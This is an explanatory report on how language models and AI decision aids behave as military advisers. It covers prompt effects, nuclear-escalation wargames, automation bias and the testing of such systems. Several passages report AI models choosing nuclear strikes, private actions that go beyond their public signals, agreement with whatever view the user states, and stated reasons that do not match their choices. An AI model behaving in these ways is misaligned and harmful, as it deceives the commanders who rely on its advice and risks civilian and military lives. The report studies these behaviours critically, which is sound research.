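A language model receives information about the battlefield only as text, which might include an officer's question, intelligence reports that other software has looked up, and standing instructions from the vendor. The model calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

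Suppose a model has processed a description of a border crisis and produced the words "We recommend". The next word might have a 60% chance of being "negotiating", a 30% chance of being "reinforcing" and a 10% chance of being "striking". Whichever word comes up becomes part of the text, so the rest of the answer will probably argue for it. Two officers who ask the same question can therefore get two well-argued memos with opposite advice. Engineers can make the software always pick the most probable word, but this mostly hides how likely the alternatives were.

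Everything in a prompt can change what advice a language model is likely to give. "Enemy brigades are massing" and "enemy brigades have begun an exercise" could describe the same satellite image, but the first reads more like the opening of a war. Assigning the model a role has a similar effect, because people write differently about what a president should do and what a lawyer should advise. If the prompt lists options but leaves out sending another drone, the answer probably won't include it either.

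Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, measured how large such effects can be. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. In a scenario where the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a nuclear launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. In the same scenario, adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English raised the figure to 93%, while an instruction to reason only in Japanese resulted in 37%.

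Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to their victims. That is plausible, but using Japanese doesn't reliably prevent launches, since five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. The game also made launching the surest way to win and never mentioned civilians, so its launch rates aren't estimates of what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

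### Invented facts, agreement and stated reasons

A model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, and this can lead it to invent facts. Staff papers usually give a missile's range, so a model drafting a staff paper will tend to give a range even if the correct figure appears nowhere in its data. Supplying intelligence reports helps, because an officer can check each claim against them. But the model may still mix up details in the reports, such as the weight limits of two bridges. Its stated confidence may also be unreliable, so asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem.

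Chat models also tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support their own views. An officer who writes "I think the enemy is bluffing, do you agree?" may get a yes whether or not the enemy is bluffing. Suppose the model would agree 90% of the time if the enemy were bluffing and 80% of the time if not. By Bayes' rule, its agreement should raise the officer's estimate that the enemy is bluffing from 50% to only 53%. An officer who instead asks for the best evidence on each side, without giving an opinion, is likely to learn more.

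A model's explanation is also generated text, so it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In Touchent's English runs with the country far ahead, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral language, compared with 11 of the other 17. The reasoning and the choice were clearly related, but Touchent notes that this doesn't show one caused the other.

An officer can test a model's stated reason for its advice by changing the fact behind it. If the model advises against firing because a hospital is nearby, the officer can remove the hospital from the description and ask again several times. If the advice stays the same, the hospital probably wasn't decisive.

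A model's stated reasons can also sound milder than the actions they support. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that American MBA students had used in four crisis exercises. The models' explanations emphasised cooperation and reducing risk, but in the exercises with two rounds, all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second. The students' choices also became more severe, so the change may have been a reasonable response to a worsening crisis, but a commander who read only the explanations could have missed it.

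The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The students weren't military experts, so a different choice wasn't necessarily worse.

### The 2024 wargames

Concern about escalation grew after two studies in 2024. In the first, Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models made decisions for invented countries and could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which makes safeguards hard to design.

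In the second study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts by giving both the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. They concluded that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' responses. Later summaries sometimes say that models are more aggressive than people, which is a stronger claim. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these results are more useful as a reason to test current models than as a description of them.

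### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran a much longer test of three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every game, the models acted as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals.

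Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced a public signal and chose a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides' actions then took effect at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. An accident could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

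Separating signals from actions made it possible to measure bluffing. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Someone who tested Claude only in minor crises would therefore have badly overestimated how well its signals predicted its actions in serious ones.

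GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back, but won six of eight games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the comparison can't fully isolate their effect. One of those scenarios also warned that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose a concession. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

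### What the 95% figure counts

Reports of the study cite a figure of 95% but differ about what it measures. In the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it refers to signalling, while in a quotation from Payne on the same page it refers to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The paper gives 95% for both. Both sides used nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, and Payne counts 20 games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Signalling could mean only announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

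The count of nuclear use is probably somewhat too high. It includes every action at or above 450 on the game's hidden scale, the value for a limited nuclear strike, but the actions at 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those occurred in three separate games in which nobody ever used one, the number of games with nuclear use would be 17, or 81%.

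Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two lesser actions by GPT-5.2 into full-scale attacks.

Accounts also differ on how often opponents de-escalated. The paper's figures cover several kinds of event.

| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action, including signalling | 268 | 25% |
| Action at 450 or above (main text) | not given | 18% |
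| Action at 450 or above (appendix) | 28 | 14% |
| Explicit threat to respond if the opponent did something | 285 | 27% |

Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions. The 18% and 14% figures could differ by a single case, since four out of 28 is 14% and five is 18%. Either way, opponents rarely backed down after an action at that level. Showing whether nuclear threats made any difference would require comparing these figures with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

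### Does the game invite escalation?

The scoring rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. A concession would usually lose territory, and the rules gave no points for saving lives or achieving a lasting truce. A threat to destroy cities also gained less territory if nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one.

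The instructions also discouraged concessions. One scenario included a warning that backing down would look weak and drive away allies, and one leader's profile described a risk-taker fond of dramatic gestures. A player trying to win therefore had little reason to make a concession, which makes the lack of concessions much less surprising.

The rules can't fully explain the results, though. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games even though the same scoring penalized restraint. Payne suspects that its training made it reluctant to escalate, and that the threat of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. The study is good evidence that a model can be restrained in one scenario and aggressive in another, but weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

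GPT-5.2's results in other studies show the effect of the setup even more clearly. In Touchent's game, which guaranteed victory without retaliation, the model launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked it to recommend an action in a range of crises, and it chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The studies also used different settings, but a single "nuclear use rate" for GPT-5.2 would be meaningless.

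A small risk in each piece of advice can also become a large one over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players choosing each turn, or about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48% of games (1 − 0.98³²) would include at least one. Choices in a real crisis aren't independent, so this calculation is only illustrative.

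Payne's models also acted as leaders, not as advisers whose suggestions a person could reject. Newer models have since replaced all three. These may be more or less cautious, so a military staff would have to test the model it uses.

### Restraint and inconsistent answers

Jensen and colleagues' test is closer to real advice because the models recommended actions instead of playing leaders. Eight models answered questions about 76 crises. For each crisis, they could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

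The models were much more restrained than Payne's results might suggest. Each of the eight recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers from Baidu's ERNIE, the lowest share, and 23% from GLM, the highest. Two of the five options were nuclear, so choosing at random would have given 40%. But without answers from human experts for comparison, nobody can say whether the models' rates are too high.

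Inconsistency was a bigger problem. The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the questions, and that share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Even a fairly strong preference can produce such disagreement. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it five times in a row in only about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). An officer who asks once can't tell whether the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten or half the time. Asking several times would show this, but a consistent answer isn't necessarily a good one. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

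On average, models also recommended a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. Adding sentences that warned of a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They increased DeepSeek's rate by about 8 percentage points and had no significant effect on five of the other models.

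Free-text answers are inconsistent too. Shrivastava and colleagues' *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five older models and found that their answers differed in meaning, not just in wording. Answers were more consistent when the question concerned a specific incident than when it described the crisis in general. The study suggests this is because a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. Asking narrower questions may therefore give steadier advice, but it could also exclude a better option that nobody had considered.

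Users may be able to reduce escalation without retraining a model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier study's wargame and report that escalation fell substantially. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This is good evidence that escalation isn't a fixed property of these models. But it also means an officer's choice of instructions can affect the advice, as Touchent's figures of 40% and 93% show.

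In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that Payne's abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay's own simulations used concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use in these simulations was usually limited and tended to occur when a side was about to lose a regional war, not when its survival was at stake.

Keay says exercises with people led to similar conclusions, but he had given the model material that included lessons from wargames, so some of this agreement may be circular. His article also gives no rates that can be compared directly with Payne's results.

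### Using a model to criticise a plan

Keay thinks language models are more useful for exploring how a crisis could develop than for predicting how it will. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) takes a similar view. It uses games between models to study how conflicts work, without claiming that the models behave like human leaders.

A staff could use a model in this way to challenge its assumptions. In the river-crossing example, officers might ask what would have to be true for the ford plan to fail. One possible answer is that rain upstream could make the ford too deep, and a patrol could then measure the depth. This can be worthwhile even if most of the model's objections are wrong. If nine out of ten are useless and each takes two minutes to check, the staff spends 20 minutes to find one that could save the plan.

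One of Payne's games shows why asking a model how its forecast could fail can be more useful than asking only for the forecast. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, five steps higher on the game's scale, and an accident turned that into a full-scale attack. Because Gemini had already noted the danger, a list of ways its forecast could fail might have included the strike.

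Staff can also use a model to argue the enemy's side when nobody is free to do so or when people are reluctant to criticise a commander's plan. Models can draw on published doctrine to do this. In a small follow-up test by Jensen and colleagues, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues found that models couldn't meaningfully represent differences between opponents. A model also can't know an enemy commander's private plans unless someone supplies that intelligence. Its account of the enemy's thinking provides no new evidence, so it is best used as a list of questions for intelligence analysts.

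The third use is to widen the range of options. In the same follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers and propose their own. On arms control, the models did this in 14 of 24 cases, each time suggesting conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had left out. The DASH experiments showed that planning tools can already generate options faster than people, but a model that can go beyond a given list could find a different kind of option.

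A model asked for objections will usually produce some even if the plan is sound, so the number of objections is weak evidence about the plan's quality. Ten objections from one model may also share a mistaken assumption, just as ten plans can. An objection is useful only if it contains something the staff can check.

Using models as critics is easier to justify than following their recommendations, because a bad objection usually wastes only the time needed to reject it. But none of these studies tested whether staffs make better plans with a model as critic. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying how models' tendencies affect people's decisions in more realistic settings.

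## How commanders and staff respond to machine advice

Advice improves a decision only if the person who receives it follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. People tend to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence themselves, which is called automation bias, but they also tend to reject software's advice even when the software has the better record, which is called algorithm aversion.

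### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer who approves a strike on a tractor because the software labelled it a gun makes an error of commission. A driver who takes a road because the detector missed a launcher there and the map shows none makes an error of omission. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so errors of omission may attract less attention.

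Aversion often begins with a visible mistake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time and an analyst 84% of the time. If the detector labels a cloud as a bus, an error the analyst would never make, she may take it as proof that the software is unreliable. If she then stops using it, she will make 11 more mistakes in every 100 cases.

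A long run of correct outputs has the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when software was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Manson's artillery targeter fits this pattern. He was sceptical at first, according to GZERO Media, but later clicked "accept, accept, accept". The story doesn't show that any of those targets were wrong, but accepting every one suggests that he wasn't checking them.

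*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose software makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and the staff catch eight, so two get through. If a better version makes only two mistakes but the staff catch neither, two still get through. The better version makes each decision riskier only if the staff check so much less that more mistakes get through than before.

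### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on military advice, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in training, and whether its answer was right.

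People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was randomly right about half the time, so it would have contradicted participants in about half of those rounds. If almost nobody changed an answer that matched the advice, people changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance was 25% for them, 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Switching can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so the lower rate among those with the most background could reflect either better judgement or stubbornness. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70%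 as AI background increased, which suggests that knowledge improved their judgement.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Of the trials in the easier rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and civilians an 18.2% chance.

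This is encouraging, but the groups differed in more than military education. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%. The civilians did hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap in how the groups responded to advice remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but the civilians had taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training caused the difference.

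The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which would produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include trials in which the adviser agreed with the cadet. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switched, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

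### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

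| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Most first answers were right, so most of its objections were wrong. After those objections, the online group did worse than if they had tossed a coin. When the robot agreed, people became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was no sign that they were right.

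The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that showed its view in a text box. A label on a military map might therefore be about as persuasive as a talking robot.

Participants weren't necessarily being foolish. On average, they were only about 55% confident in their first answers. If someone is 55% sure and assumes the robot is right 75% of the time, its disagreement should lower her confidence to

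(0.55 × 0.25) ÷ (0.55 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.75) ≈ 29%

Switching is then the sensible choice. The mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent, and nobody told participants how accurate it had been. A commander may also never learn whether a target was genuine, but an analyst can often zoom in or ask for another sensor.

The participants were students and members of the public, with no training for the task, no standing orders and no responsibility for real deaths. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and recommend testing people with relevant expertise. The results show that people can readily defer to a machine when they are unsure, but the 58% and 67% figures cannot be used to estimate how often officers would.

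### Experiments with military personnel

By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest study of military personnel, reports strong evidence of aversion to machine advice in its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Its two experiments used a replica of a real targeting system and involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

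The sample and the realistic interface make this better evidence about soldiers than Holbrook's experiments. But a comparison with human advisers can't show whether people trust software the right amount. Someone who approves 90% of human recommendations and 80% of the software's would count as averse to software, even if only half of the software's recommendations were sound.

The result also seems to conflict with an Israeli officer's account of spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. People in an experiment have no quota of targets to meet, which could explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues think reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

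Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months using either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. After this advice, 48.8% of cadets with the robot and 47.6% of those with the human changed their choice. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians.

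There was no right answer, so the study measures influence rather than automation bias. No group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. With 41 cadets in one group and 21 in the other, chance would typically shift the difference between them by about 13 percentage points, so the similar percentages are weak evidence that robots and people are equally persuasive. The second reversal is more worrying because it suggests that how an officer weighs civilian lives may depend on which recommendation came last.

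### When a person makes good software worse

Military policy often treats human review as a safeguard, but review can add mistakes as well as remove them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination falls at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

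An invented example shows how an analyst using software can do better than she would alone but worse than the software. Suppose she identifies 70% of vehicles correctly and the software identifies 90%, each vehicle is either a tank or a truck, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 63, both are wrong in three, and they disagree in 34. The software is right in 27 of those disagreements. If the analyst picks a side at random, the pair gets 63 + 17 = 80 cases right. She could match the software by always accepting its answer, but to beat it she would have to choose correctly in more than 27 of the 34 disagreements.

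Vaccaro and colleagues found losses of this kind when the AI was better than the people, and gains when the people were better, possibly because people who are good at a task are also good at spotting a bad answer.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer review in which AI agents do most of the searching and analysis, puts the average loss at −0.35, with a range of −0.52 to −0.18. This range overlaps with the earlier review's, so the difference doesn't show that combinations of people and AI have become worse. Both reviews show that an armed force can't assume a person's approval makes the output more accurate. But they cover many kinds of task, and a loss on an ordinary task doesn't mean an army should remove people from targeting. A person may have information the software lacks, such as news of a local ceasefire, and someone has to be responsible for the decision.

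### Workload, rank and seeing the answer first

People tend to rely on advice more when a task is hard. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both time limits and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Some of the increase was probably reasonable, since a person who can't see the aircraft's tail has less reason to defend an answer. In Holbrook's experiments, people who deferred to the robot had been about 50% confident in their own answers, compared with about 66% for those who didn't defer.

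Heavy workload can also lead to under-reliance. A crew that gets hundreds of false alerts may stop reading them and then miss a true one.

None of these experiments varied rank. Kahn and colleagues list sergeants and mid- to late-career officers among the groups to study next. Experience might help officers notice a wrong answer, or make them too sure of their own. In the aircraft experiment, people with perfect practice scores switched their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. But a colonel's confidence may come from his rank rather than from recent practice. If he agrees with the machine, he can also add to its influence, because a sergeant who doubts a target then has to contradict both.

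People may also respond differently to machine advice if they form their own answer first. Horowitz and Kahn had participants answer before they received advice, as did Holbrook and colleagues. Maven usually puts its yellow box on the video straight away, so an analyst may never form an independent opinion. The experiments could therefore underestimate automation bias in practice. They could also overestimate aversion, since people who have already committed to an answer may want to defend it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced excessive trust. Deciding before seeing the advice might have a similar effect, but their own experiments couldn't test this because no participant saw the robot's answer first.

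### Patriot and Aegis

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show the danger of relying too much on automation. American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, hit a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three airmen aboard. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in the automated aid started a series of human and machine failures, and the established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made those failures more likely.

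Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships, has automatic modes. But the captain decides how much to automate, and crews normally keep the decision to fire for themselves. This gives them a chance to catch the software's errors, though it lets them overrule the software when it is right.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case of aversion to the machine. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. That interpretation is debatable, because the crew may instead have misread or overlooked the evidence. Either way, the correct information was available and the crew acted on an incorrect belief.

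Making crews more suspicious of their software might have helped the Patriot batteries, but it could have made the mistake on the Vincennes more likely. These accidents show that neither automation by default nor a person's final decision is enough to prevent a disaster. They can't show which of the two is safer overall, because that would require knowing how often crews using each one correctly held fire.

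### Do explanations and displayed uncertainty help?

A confidence score can help people decide when to rely on software. In the earlier example, the analyst was right 70% of the time and the software 90%. Suppose the software gives high scores to 80 of 100 answers, of which 78 are right, and low scores to the other 20, of which 12 are right. The analyst accepts the high-scoring answers and uses her own judgement for the rest. If she is still right 70% of the time in those 20 cases, which are harder for the software, she gets 14 of them right. Together they get 92 right, compared with 90 for the software alone.

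Experiments have produced less impressive results. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, describing the AI adviser as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points and made little difference to people who generally distrusted AI. In the West Point comparison, the description made almost no difference to the young civilians, but cadets switched nearly twice as often when they thought the adviser had been extensively tested.

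Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the description gave no information about accuracy. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which would be sensible in a real unit only if the claim were true and the tests resembled the conditions the unit faced.

Explanations can also increase trust without improving decisions. Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between software and human intelligence officers. That would be helpful if the software were as reliable as the officers, but harmful if it were less reliable. According to the study's abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but higher approval rates aren't evidence that participants made fewer wrong decisions.

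Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A general warning may not help much. Holbrook's robot told participants that it could be wrong, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. Because every participant was warned, the experiment can't show whether the warning had a small effect. Even a precise number can mislead people who misread probabilities.

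Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations at the same time for choices about values. An officer who sees the likely casualties among soldiers and civilians together is less likely to be swayed by whichever argument came last.

### The dispute over remedies

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* rejects the idea that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology. There is less agreement about what to change instead of the technology.

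Kahn and colleagues emphasise training. They want people's expectations of a system to match its real accuracy, and they think the cadets' results show that education can reduce automation bias. Training is cheap compared with redesigning a headquarters, and an army can start it immediately. But the study doesn't identify which part of West Point's programme helped, if any did. Officers also need regular feedback to keep their trust in line with a system's accuracy, which changes with conditions.

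In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate. They say commanders need to trust a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, as well as the institution around it. They consider trust in the institution the hardest part and arguably the most important. They want armed forces to rethink the size, location and composition of headquarters, as well as training and careers, so that future commanders can work with software and challenge it.

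The Patriot accidents and the Minab strike support this view. No individual operator chose the Patriot's usual settings, and officials said staff in the Minab case bypassed warnings because they were in a hurry. Training people to notice warnings is of limited use if their superiors reward them for ignoring the warnings. But Balis and O'Neill base their proposals on existing literature and interviews, not on a comparison of headquarters, so it isn't known which changes would work. The paper also carries the name of QinetiQ, a defence company whose business includes helping armed forces adopt new technology.

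CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* suggests a more modest change, in which units would appoint an officer to record both software flaws and users' mistakes, much as they already record accidents. These records could show whether staff accept too many bad outputs or reject too many good ones.

Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, thinks the focus on reliability is too narrow. He accepts it for software that identifies vehicles, because someone can check the answer and retrain the model. But a prediction of enemy intent may be impossible to check yet, and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available. He would therefore assess how well people and software together "fit" the situation. He would test whether the system presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations that suit the context, leads to timely decisions, and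 learns from the results. Commanders would repeat these tests in every decision cycle to notice when the staff's understanding was drifting from events.

This is a useful way to think about plans, since a staff with accurate software can still misunderstand the enemy. It is much less useful for approving targets. Pfaff compares a command to a predator that needs to catch only enough prey to survive, but a force that strikes enough real targets to win may still kill many civilians by mistake. A confident staff might also conclude that it fits the situation well just before a surprise attack. Pfaff gives no threshold for good fit and no experiment showing that different commanders would judge it the same way.

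Assessing fit also requires measuring reliability. A commander can't tell whether the map shows the enemy accurately without knowing how often its symbols are wrong. A record of those errors would be a better starting point for Manson's targeter than a general lesson about trust, but he could use it only if his superiors gave him enough time to reject a target.

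## Testing a system before and during use

An officer can know how often a system's output is wrong only if somebody has checked a fair sample of it. Testers can do this before a system enters service, but they have to continue afterwards, because engineers update the models and the enemy changes its behaviour.

### What a test has to specify

A test needs a more specific question than whether the detector works. One example is whether four analysts using the detector over farmland in winter can find more missile launchers in an hour than the same four could without it, while making no more than one false nomination in 20. This question specifies the task, the conditions, the comparison and the limit on errors, and answering it tests the people along with the software.

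The limit, like the threshold for a strike, should reflect how bad each kind of error would be. Testers should set it before they see the results, because afterwards they can easily find reasons to accept a disappointing score.

A test that leaves out the analysts can mislead, because people sometimes overrule software that is right. The people in the comparison should also be doing their usual job, unlike the planners in the DASH-3 experiment.

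The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists poor coverage of operating environments, including arctic and tropical ones, as a common problem in the test plans that DOT&E approved with caveats. Maven's detection models reportedly did much worse in snow and jungle, and a test in dry, open country would have missed both problems.

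DOT&E also favours a method called design of experiments, in which testers vary the conditions in planned combinations. Testers could have used it in the Air Force's failed target-recognition test to separate the effects of the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles. With two settings for each, they would have needed only eight combinations.

### Laboratory scores, exercises and war

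A laboratory test runs a model on images or records for which testers already know the right answers. It is cheap and exactly repeatable, and it can include thousands of cases, so it is the best way to find out whether a new version beats the old one on the same data. But it can't show what a tired staff would do with the output, or how the model would handle anything missing from the test data.

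The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, distinguishes developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing checks that a system can meet its design requirements. In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it in conditions like those they expect to face.

New equipment often does badly in such tests. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E assessed 11 systems for operational effectiveness and found four effective, four partially effective and three ineffective. Over the previous nine years, it found 89 of 167 effective. The office tests everything from trucks to submarines, so these figures don't measure AI software. They are still a good reason not to treat a laboratory score as a forecast of field performance.

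A military exercise can serve as an operational test. The organisers know where they put the practice targets, so they can count both misses and false alerts. They can also see whether the network delivers data in time and whether the staff can keep up. However, exercises usually have few targets, and the opposing side has less reason to hide and deceive than a real enemy does.

Using a system in war tests it against a real enemy, but evaluators usually can't learn what the right answers were. Wartime records can show how many people used the system and how fast they worked, and they sometimes prove that it made a particular mistake, but they rarely show how often it was right.

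### Scarlet Dragon

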